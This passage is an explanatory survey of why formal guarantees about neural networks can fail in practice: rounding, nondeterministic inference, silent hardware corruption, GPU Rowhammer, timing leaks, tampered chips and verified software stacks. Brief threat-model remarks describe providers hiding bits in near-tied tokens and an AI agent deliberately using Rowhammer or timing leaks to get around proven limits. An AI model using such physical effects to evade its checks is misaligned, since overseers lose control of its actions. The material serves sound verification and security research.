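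Rounding also makes it harder to judge verifiers. The organisers of the 2026 competition ran every reported counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample violated the property only when they allowed an error of 10^-4 in the output, the tool that reported it still got its points, but the result did not count against tools that had declared the property true. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on how the software does the arithmetic.

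### Language models at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a language model always outputs the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic the same prompt would always produce the same text, apart from ties. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by giving the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

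All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This difference is harmless, but each new token depends on the text before it, so one changed token can affect everything that follows.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems. The first two models in the table write out long reasoning before they answer.

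| Model | AIME'24: bfloat16 / single precision | MATH500: bfloat16 / single precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 0 | 1.04 / 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point. But its texts varied much more than its scores. In bfloat16, it produced different texts across configurations for over 90 per cent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2 per cent in single precision.

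Outputs begin to differ where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one configuration, but in another "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Long reasoning contains many such choices, so even rare changes eventually affect most answers. A token with a probability of 99 per cent is much less likely to lose its lead.

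Averages are more stable than single answers. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 runs per problem at temperature 0.7, each model's AIME'24 score had a standard deviation of less than 0.9 points across six configurations. Someone estimating how often a model makes mistakes can therefore average many runs and treat the remaining variation as noise. But a single run at temperature zero does not establish what the model will write the next time it receives the same prompt.

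*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures the probabilities directly, comparing several models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, and finds similar variation in all of them. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly change, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 change the most. This also affects BEAVER, which multiplies token probabilities to bound the probability of a bad answer. If each token's probability could be 1 per cent too low, the probability of a 32-token answer could be too low by a factor of 1.01^32, or about 1.37. A guarantee that also holds for other configurations would therefore need an extra margin.

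### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main operations that do this, and with them all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

A fixed order slows the computation because it sometimes leaves cores idle. Matrix multiplication, the operation that takes most of the time, became about 20 per cent slower. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests and the fixed-order version took 42, or 61.5 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of 34.35 per cent in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

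Results can still change when the operator switches to a different type of GPU or updates the software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a system that gives exactly the same results on different GPU designs. It restricts all arithmetic to one instruction, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds the result once. A published standard defines the instruction's result exactly, so every chip that follows the standard must return the same digits.

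Yuan and colleagues instead keep the usual software but calculate in single precision, which makes the errors smaller. This takes about twice as much memory and time as bfloat16. Their LayerCast method reduces the memory by 34 per cent by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before use. In their tests, up to 3.4 per cent of answers still differed between configurations, so this is not enough for a guarantee.

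A fixed order of operations makes tests repeatable and lets a verifier know which calculation to follow. It does not bring the deployed network closer to the theoretical one, and a prompt that produces a harmful answer will produce it every time.

### Verifying integers and program code

Developers can avoid most of the problem by replacing floating-point numbers with integers. The order of integer additions does not affect the result, as long as no total is too large to store. If a network's weights are stored as multiples of 1/128, a weight of 0.33 becomes 42/128, or about 0.328, and the network calculates with the integer 42. The network must still round between layers to keep the numbers small, but the developers can specify exactly how.

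Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, verify quantized networks for processors that have only integer arithmetic. They translate every operation exactly, including the rounding, into a standard optimisation problem. A proof then covers the integer network as the processor should run it, but not the original network, which has slightly different weights and may be more accurate. The proof still has to deal with all the combinations of active and inactive units that make verification hard in exact arithmetic.

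Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. Even a very short program can behave differently in floating-point arithmetic than in exact arithmetic. Some networks use the function x / (|x| + 1) in place of the S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as x rises. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would wrongly conclude that the program's output never decreases.

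Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs in C, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program, either from how they had built it or from trying every input. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on the programs. On average, the verifiers returned the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They returned no usable answer for the rest, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

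Verifying the code is difficult partly because C does not fully specify functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, so different libraries can return slightly different values. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers the code for these functions, but the results improved only slightly. A successful proof of this kind would cover details that a proof about the theoretical network leaves out, such as number formats and the order of operations in the code, but it would still depend on the compiler and the chip.

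### Certificates that include rounding

Murray keeps the proof about the theoretical network and adds a separate limit on the rounding error. The method starts from the margin m, which is the gap between the highest score and another label's score. It also uses a number L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the picture changes. In exact arithmetic, no change of size ε or less can make the other label win if

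m > L × ε.

In floating-point arithmetic, no such L exists, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two pictures are. Murray therefore calculates two error limits. The first, E₁, covers the original picture, where the computer has measured the margin. The second, E₂, covers every changed picture within distance ε. The certifier accepts the picture only if

m − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

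for every other label, where m is now the margin that the computer measured. Suppose m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The exact margin can fall by up to 1.5, which leaves 0.5. If E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.2, a margin of 0.2 remains and the certifier accepts the picture. If both are 0.3, it refuses.

The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it accepted no pictures for the altered networks at the normal sizes of change. The table shows the percentage of test inputs it certified for some ordinary networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used measurements from that run to tighten the error limits.

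| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

On a laptop, each input took 2 to 16 milliseconds, after a calculation of at most a few minutes per network. Accounting for rounding is therefore practical for some tasks, though on the photographs it removed more than half of the certificates before the measurements. GPUPoly, an older verifier that allows for rounding, lost far more certificates. In single precision, it verified only 0.02 per cent of the clothing pictures, compared with 49.43 per cent when rounding was negligible.

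These certificates cover simple ReLU networks in single precision. At 16 bits, the error limits are so large that the certifier accepts nothing. The underlying error limit holds for any order of additions, but Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order, and the program that calculates the certificates is not verified. Large language models depend on specialised operations and low-precision hardware, which Murray leaves for future work.

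### Checking which model ran

A proof about a network is no use to customers if the provider runs a different network. A hospital that pays to use a verified model over the internet might receive answers from a cheaper model, or from the right model with altered weights. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights, it can rerun some prompts and compare the answers.

If a checker reruns a query with the same fixed order of operations on matching hardware, its answer should be identical to the provider's, so any difference is evidence of a fault or a substitution. Suppose a provider always used a different model, and that model wrote different answers. Checking one answer in 100 at random would have a less than 1 per cent chance (0.99^500) of missing the substitution after 500 answers. But a single false answer would have a 99 per cent chance of going unchecked.

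Without a fixed order, the hospital has to accept small differences, though it can use error limits like those in *TAO* to judge whether rounding could explain them. A dishonest provider can then choose either token wherever two are almost tied, and five such choices in an answer could carry five bits of hidden information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which addresses the related danger of someone stealing a model's weights, reports a test with thousands of answers from OpenAI's models, using fixed settings for the random draws. The answers differed at only a few token positions, which suggests that a checker could leave a provider few such choices.

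Cryptographic proofs of execution let a customer check an answer without having the weights or running the model again. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that these weights produce this answer from this prompt under stated rules of arithmetic. A small program can check the proof quickly. If a chip fault changes the answer, the provider cannot produce a valid proof for it, as long as the cryptography is secure.

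Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the network. The usual methods also work with integers, so the developers first have to convert the network. If someone has already verified a property of the converted network, the customer knows that the property holds for the answer they received. Otherwise, the proof shows only that the provider ran the stated weights correctly on one prompt, and those weights may still produce a harmful answer.

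## Does the hardware stay within its digital design?

A fixed order of operations makes a network's output repeatable only if the chip carries out every operation correctly. People who write proofs about programs usually assume that it does, and model the chip as a digital machine in which every signal is 0 or 1 and every instruction does what the manual describes. Voltages and charges in a real chip vary continuously, and engineers have to keep the chip behaving like the digital machine.

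Digital chips use margins to keep small disturbances from changing a result. In one older family of 5-volt chips, a gate (a circuit that performs one logical operation) outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate accepts anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. Noise can therefore shift the voltage between the two gates by almost 0.4 volts without changing the result. The next gate outputs a clean 0 or 1 again, so small disturbances do not add up. A clock provides a similar margin in time, because each step lasts long enough for the voltages to settle. Main memory stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to restore it many times a second.

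These margins are reliable only within a certain range of temperatures and supply voltages, and only if the chip has no defects and has not aged too much. The digital model, though an extremely good approximation, can therefore fail.

### Wrong results without an error signal

Research on silent data corruption used to concentrate on radiation, which can flip a bit in a healthy chip at random. In 2021, two companies reported that defective chips were a much larger problem than this research had suggested. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook, now Meta, which found hundreds of faulty processors. On one of them, a single core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1^52 right. A program that used the same power function to work out file sizes got zero for a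 file that had contents and left it out of a database. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) reports a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google.

More recent counts include the chips that run AI. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips at Google silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips of the past. Google's known defective AI accelerators produced a median of about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours).

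By the Google figures, a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten defective ones, which would together produce a wrong output every four or five days if they all failed at the median rate. This estimate is rough, since operators remove the defective chips they find and some chips fail far more often than the median, but it is close to what developers have reported. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents detected in 35 million GPU-hours of language model training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, or about one every eight days for 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure.

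The faults can be very hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They then repeated the matrix multiplication that caused the error 920,000 times and saw three different wrong results. Where the right answer was −8.58 × 10^20, the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

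*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the same company. When the researchers reran the computations that had first raised an alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts. They also tested matrix multiplication in several number formats on four GPUs where it was faulty. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats and wrong results in at least one other format. Two gave wrong results with 8-bit integers, so a developer who switches to integers to avoid rounding problems can still get wrong results from a defective chip.

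Training can often succeed despite such faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanent GPU faults during training, and in 57 to 76 per cent of runs the finished model predicted text as well as one trained without faults. The other runs crashed or produced a worse model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) finds that training on faulty machines can produce different weights even when the training loss, which measures prediction errors, hardly changes. The different weights do not undermine a proof about the finished network, because the verifier examines whatever weights training produced. A fault while the network is in use is more serious for the proof, because the output may differ from the one those weights should produce.

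### Disturbed memory cells

Rapidly accessing one row of memory cells can make cells in neighbouring rows lose charge, which flips the bits they store. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. A program may therefore be able to change another's memory on real hardware even if it has been proved never to write to that memory in the digital model.

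Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show the effect on a separate graphics card. They produced only eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, but a single flip could cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent. One flip can do this much damage because, in the 16-bit format used for these weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a small weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 then becomes about 655, far larger than the other weights in its sum.

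NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair such flips. This stopped the earlier attacks. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much stronger version of the effect. With error correction off, they caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of NVIDIA card. With it on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the card until it was reset. Some errors also went undetected, and the researchers showed that an ordinary user's program could take full control of the computer.

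NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. According to an advisory from the research computing network OSG (2026), Rowhammer affects this kind of memory in general, not only NVIDIA's products. However, the GPUThor tests covered workstation cards, and many data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory. The attacker must also run a program on the GPU. Operators can reduce the danger by keeping untrusted programs off the GPUs that hold important networks, but this is harder if the network is itself an agent that writes and runs GPU code.

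### Leaks through timing

A chip can return every result correctly and still leak secret data through how long its operations take. The best-known example is Spectre, a group of weaknesses that researchers made public in 2018. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program's output is unaffected. But the discarded work may have changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory that programs can share. Another program may then be able to infer something about the secret data from how quickly its own memory requests finish.

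A proof that the results are correct does not rule out this kind of leak, because the leak leaves the results correct. Such a proof would hold for Pérez-Acle's programs that published the same sequence at two speeds, even though anyone with a stopwatch could tell which of two values the secret had. Even a slow leak can matter, since one bit a second would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes.

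To rule out such leaks, the specification has to cover time as well as output. Programmers of cryptographic software often write code that runs the same sequence of instructions and memory accesses for every key. Proving that this prevents leaks also requires an accurate model of the processor's caches and guesses, and manufacturers do not publish every detail of these. A proof that an agent cannot learn other users' passwords has to cover timing, but a proof that a program never outputs a certain command does not, unless the agent can use what it learns to get around the program.

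### Changes made in manufacture

Chips pass through many companies before they reach a buyer, and someone at one of these companies could change the design. The altered chip might still execute every documented instruction correctly, as with the hidden capacitor that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. Manufacturers also add undocumented circuits for their own tests, so an undocumented feature is not necessarily malicious.

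Testing is a poor way to find a deliberate change. If a hidden circuit responds to only one 64-bit number, trying every number at a billion a second would take 585 years. A laboratory can take a chip apart and compare its layers with the design, but this destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample. If an attacker altered one chip in 1,000, a random sample of 50 would include no altered chips about 95 per cent of the time. The comparison also fails if the attacker changed the design itself.

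Engineers can estimate how often a worn circuit makes mistakes, but failure rates are of little use against a hidden circuit that an attacker can trigger when it will do the most damage.

### A circuit that used what the digital model leaves out

In an experiment presented in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a computer search for a circuit by trying out designs on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner of it (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The circuit was meant to tell apart two electrical tones, of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by settling its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

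Telling the tones apart would be easy with a clock to time them, but the circuit had no clock and no outside components. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do it.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each setting all 100 cells. The computer loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and measured the output voltage. A string scored higher if its average voltage differed more between the two tones. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining strings, mostly high-scoring ones, and changing a few bits at random.

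At first no circuit could do the task. After 2,550 generations, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Designers normally keep the transistors in a gate fully on or fully off, but the search used whatever the transistors did when connected in unusual ways. By about generation 4,100, the circuit worked perfectly. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

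Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without affecting the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant badly impaired the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used the value it calculated. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect others through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, but did not establish which.

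The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C, centred on 31 °C, that it was exposed to during the search. The output flickered for the faster tone when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and for the slower tone when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

Thompson expected the circuit to fail on another chip of the same type, because no two chips have exactly the same electrical properties. He did not test this in the paper, but he did try a different area of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, although another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect. After 100 more generations, the search had restored perfect performance.

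An analyst with all 1,800 bits and the chip's manual could not have explained this circuit, because in the digital model a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it. Human designers divide a chip into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because nobody could keep track of every electrical effect while designing it. Thompson's search had no such restriction. It scored each circuit only by a voltage measured on the real chip, so it could keep any physical effect that improved the score.

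Ordinary training on digital chips, by contrast, changes numbers in memory, not the wiring, and calculates each change from digital results. As long as those results are correct, the exact voltages behind them have no effect on the score, so training cannot select for them. Developers also routinely copy trained weights to other chips, where a network that relied on the quirks of one chip would stop working properly.

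This protection is weaker if the score includes a physical measurement. For example, a search that rewards programs for running fast on a real chip can find programs that exploit undocumented details of the chip's caches. An AI agent that can run its own code could also deliberately use a physical effect such as Rowhammer, without any training on that chip, because researchers have published descriptions of the effect.

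### Error correction, screening and repeated work

A simple error-correcting code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If one copy of a 0 flips, the other two outvote it, but if two copies flip, the vote returns a 1. Real memory uses a more efficient code that repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, so the memory may change the wrong bit and report nothing unusual.

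Error-correcting codes protect stored data but not calculations. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between recorded memory errors and silent corruption on their defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues found one faulty GPU whose memory flipped a bit without triggering error correction. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates faults throughout a GPU, finds that single-bit flips are a minority of the corruptions. A system that has passed tests with single-bit flips may therefore be less robust than it seems.

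Operators also screen chips for defects, but many faults appear only after a chip has passed its tests. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked showed up in tests before deployment, and about 40 per cent appeared around a year into use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs. At Google, Mitra and colleagues found that pre-deployment tests caught 12 per cent of the defective machines of one type.

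Repeating suspicious calculations during real work catches more. Lei and colleagues did this at ByteDance with a slowdown of only 0.86 per cent, and other checks found just one additional faulty GPU. In the training run described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of the steps on suspicion, and 6 per cent of those, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, involved real hardware corruption. For models already in use, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a method that detects unusual behaviour and tries again, which removes up to 95 per cent of silent corruptions and takes about 4 per cent more time.

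### Adding hardware faults to a guarantee

Since none of these methods removes every fault, a guarantee about the real system has to include the chance of one. Let p be the proved limit on the probability of failure when the hardware works correctly, and f the probability that the hardware goes wrong during the task. A failure requires at least one of these to happen, so

P(failure) ≤ p + f.

The 18 incidents at ByteDance amount to about 5 × 10^-7 per GPU-hour. If a proof gave a p of 10^-12 for an hour's work on one such GPU, the total would still be about 5 × 10^-7, and a better proof would make almost no difference. The incident rate is an average over many GPUs, most of which have no such fault, while a defective one may fail repeatedly. It also includes only the faults that the monitor detected.

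Redundancy can reduce f. Suppose two computers run the same program, and the system acts only if their answers agree. Each computer gives a wrong answer with probability 10^-6 in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both are wrong is

10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-12.

The chance of a wrong action is even lower, because the two wrong answers would also have to match. But suppose there is also a shared cause, such as a flaw in the chip design, that makes both computers give the same wrong answer with probability 10^-8. The total is now about

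10^-12 + 10^-8 ≈ 10^-8,

which is 10,000 times as high as the calculation for independent failures suggests. Adding a third computer would reduce the chance that all three fail independently to 10^-18, but if the shared cause affected the third one too, the total would remain about 10^-8. Making each computer ten times as reliable would not help much either.

Repeating a calculation can miss an error if both runs share its cause. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes an example from Google's 2021 paper, in which a faulty core made a mistake when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting. A test that did both on that core would find nothing wrong, but decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish. Getting the same answer twice from one chip is therefore much weaker evidence that the answer is correct than getting it from two chips. Chips from different manufacturers would share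 fewer faults, but their answers may also differ through rounding, so the operator would have to specify the arithmetic exactly or accept small differences. If both computers run the same network, a flaw in its weights affects both, whatever chips they use.

It is also hard to show that failures from a shared cause are as rare as 10^-8 an hour. At that rate, one pair of computers would run for about 11,400 years on average before one such failure, and 10,000 pairs running together would take more than a year. Deliberate attacks have no stable rate to measure, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to prevent them by other means or explicitly assume that none occur.

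## Can the whole software and hardware stack be proved correct?

Unlike a defective chip, which gives wrong results on one machine, a bug in an operating system or compiler can give the same wrong result on every machine that runs it. Adding a second computer with the same software therefore doesn't protect against such a bug. But software does not wear out, and a bug is a fixed part of a program's text, so a proof can rule it out permanently. Engineers have used proofs to rule out bugs in several important programs and in parts of many chips.

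### An operating system kernel

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so a bug in it can undermine every other protection on the machine. The main theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means for every input, its C code does what its specification describes and nothing else.

The proof connects the kernel's specification to its C code. The specification might represent the programs waiting to run as a simple list, while the C code stores them as records scattered through memory, each holding the address of the next. The proof shows that if the records match the list before a kernel operation, they still match it afterwards. Since they match at the start, they match after any number of operations. The proof that a small Turing machine never halts used a closed set in the same way.

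The developers also proved that the specification prevents one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. An automatic tool checks that the compiled machine code does what the C code does. Some versions of seL4 have only some of these proofs.

Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying the kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C, which is about half a working day per line of code.

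seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors), which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code, which load the kernel and put it into a correct starting state.
- The hardware, including its caches, which must work as the model predicts.
- Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor. They must be absent or well behaved, which in practice means that someone has to verify their drivers.
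- For the proof about secrets, a model that includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know that theirs leaves out timing.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since the developers finished proving it correct in 2009. In the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about compilers and hardware. The verified code also received far more scrutiny than most software, so the proof may not be the only reason for its record. Still, the contrast within one project is good evidence that proofs work and that the remaining bugs are in the trusted base.

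The list is a problem for AI servers because their GPUs access memory directly and the servers have many processor cores. The multicore version of seL4 is one of the versions without a full proof.

### Joining the layers

A compiler translates source code into machine code. The seL4 developers check the output of an ordinary compiler each time they use it. The C compiler CompCert instead comes with a proof that, for any source program with a well-defined meaning, the machine code it produces behaves accordingly. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Researchers who tested a range of compilers with random programs found wrong translations in all of them except the 2011 development version of CompCert, which they tested for about six years of processor time.

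A cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly can be valid and still apply to the wrong machine code if the compiler mistranslated the program. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes Rust programs that trigger known bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools.

Proofs about separate layers can join into one theorem. Write B(x) for the set of behaviours that a layer x can show, and S for the set that the specification allows. Then a full chain is

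B(chip) ⊆ B(machine code) ⊆ B(source code) ⊆ S.

Each step is a separate proof, and together they show that everything the chip does is in S. The definitions of the programming language and the instruction set are then no longer part of the trusted base, because they do not appear in the final theorem. A user still has to read S and the description of the chip. Two adjacent proofs can be combined only if they use exactly the same description of the layer between them. For example, a compiler proof that allows programs to read from any memory address cannot be combined with a chip proof that covers only addresses that are multiples of four.

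In 2021, researchers at MIT published an end-to-end proof for a small device that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network messages. The proof covers the application, the network driver, the compiler and a simple processor. It shows that the signals between the processor and its devices always fit a specification in which the light changes only after a valid message. It does not establish that the light ever responds, so a device that froze would also satisfy the specification. The proof assumes that the network hardware and the tools that turned the processor's design into a circuit work correctly.

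A chain like this does not preserve every kind of property. Suppose S allows a program to publish any digit. A program that always publishes the last digit of a password stays within S but violates secrecy. Developers therefore have to prove secrecy separately at each layer.

### How chip makers use proofs

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion, so a test of a billion random divisions would have found it only about one time in ten. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

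The Pentium divided numbers by a form of long division in base four. At each step, it looked up the next digit of the answer, from −2 to 2, in a table. It multiplied the divisor by this digit, subtracted the result from the remainder and multiplied what was left by four. The method works as long as the remainder is never larger than 8/3 of the divisor, ignoring its sign. If the divisor is 3, this limit is 8. Suppose the remainder is 7.5. The right digit is 2, and the next remainder is

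4 × (7.5 − 2 × 3) = 6,

which is within the limit. But some table entries that should have held 2 held 0. With 0 as the digit, the next remainder is 4 × 7.5 = 30, and the calculation can never recover because no digit is large enough to bring the remainder back.

An engineer proves such a divider correct by showing, for every entry in the table, that a remainder within the limit leads to another remainder within the limit. This proof fails at the wrong entries, however rarely a division reaches them. Intel and AMD both adopted formal verification for arithmetic, and in 2009 Intel engineers reported that it had replaced most testing of the execution units in one generation of processors.

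Arithmetic is well suited to proof because a published standard defines the right answer exactly. Chip makers also verify protocols, such as the rules that keep the cores' separate copies of the same data consistent. Errors in these rules may appear only when several messages arrive in a rare order. A model checker can try every order for a small number of cores, whereas tests might never produce the one that triggers the error.

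Whole chips are much harder to prove correct, because they have too many states and no single complete specification. Engineers prove properties of selected parts and simulate the rest. Simulation is too slow to cover much of a chip's working life. At 1,000 simulated cycles a second, simulating one second of a 3-gigahertz processor's work takes about 35 days.

Proofs are reaching more complicated designs. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) covers a processor design that saves time by executing instructions in a different order from the program. It proves that the design, with any number of cores, produces only results that a simpler in-order model also allows. AI agents wrote most of the proof, and the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. The agents also found an error in the specification of the out-of-order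 core and proposed the right correction. The theorem is about a design, so it does not cover the manufacturing defects and wear that cause silent data corruption.

### What AI has done to the cost

Proof-writing suits language models because, as Kleppmann points out, an AI can try again whenever the checker rejects its proof. Progress was fast in 2026. In February, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described how Claude, with human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for part of a compiler. A comparable proof of 4,200 lines had taken human experts several months. But in March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave an example of a theorem about seL4 that general language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of error messages.

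By October, AI was proving properties of software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data to a library to find crashes. For each test, Claude tried to prove that the program would exit normally on every possible input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof program Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked the results.

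EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered inputs of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 10^160,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not have replaced the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

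Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof applies only to the corrected version, so people still running the old one have no guarantee.

The theorems cover 239 entry points, not everything in the libraries. They assume that each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. RISC-V is a simple, openly published instruction set, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Proving that a program exits normally is also much weaker than proving that it gives the right answer. A decompression program that returned the wrong file without crashing would satisfy the specification. Claude proved a stronger result for the Linux kernel's version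 of zlib, a compression library, by showing that the code follows the published standard for the format.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a security firm's later proof for x86, which covers a whole run of a program, including the standard library's start-up code. One routine in that code, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library and 316 in the x86 library. The researchers had to assume one specific processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins.

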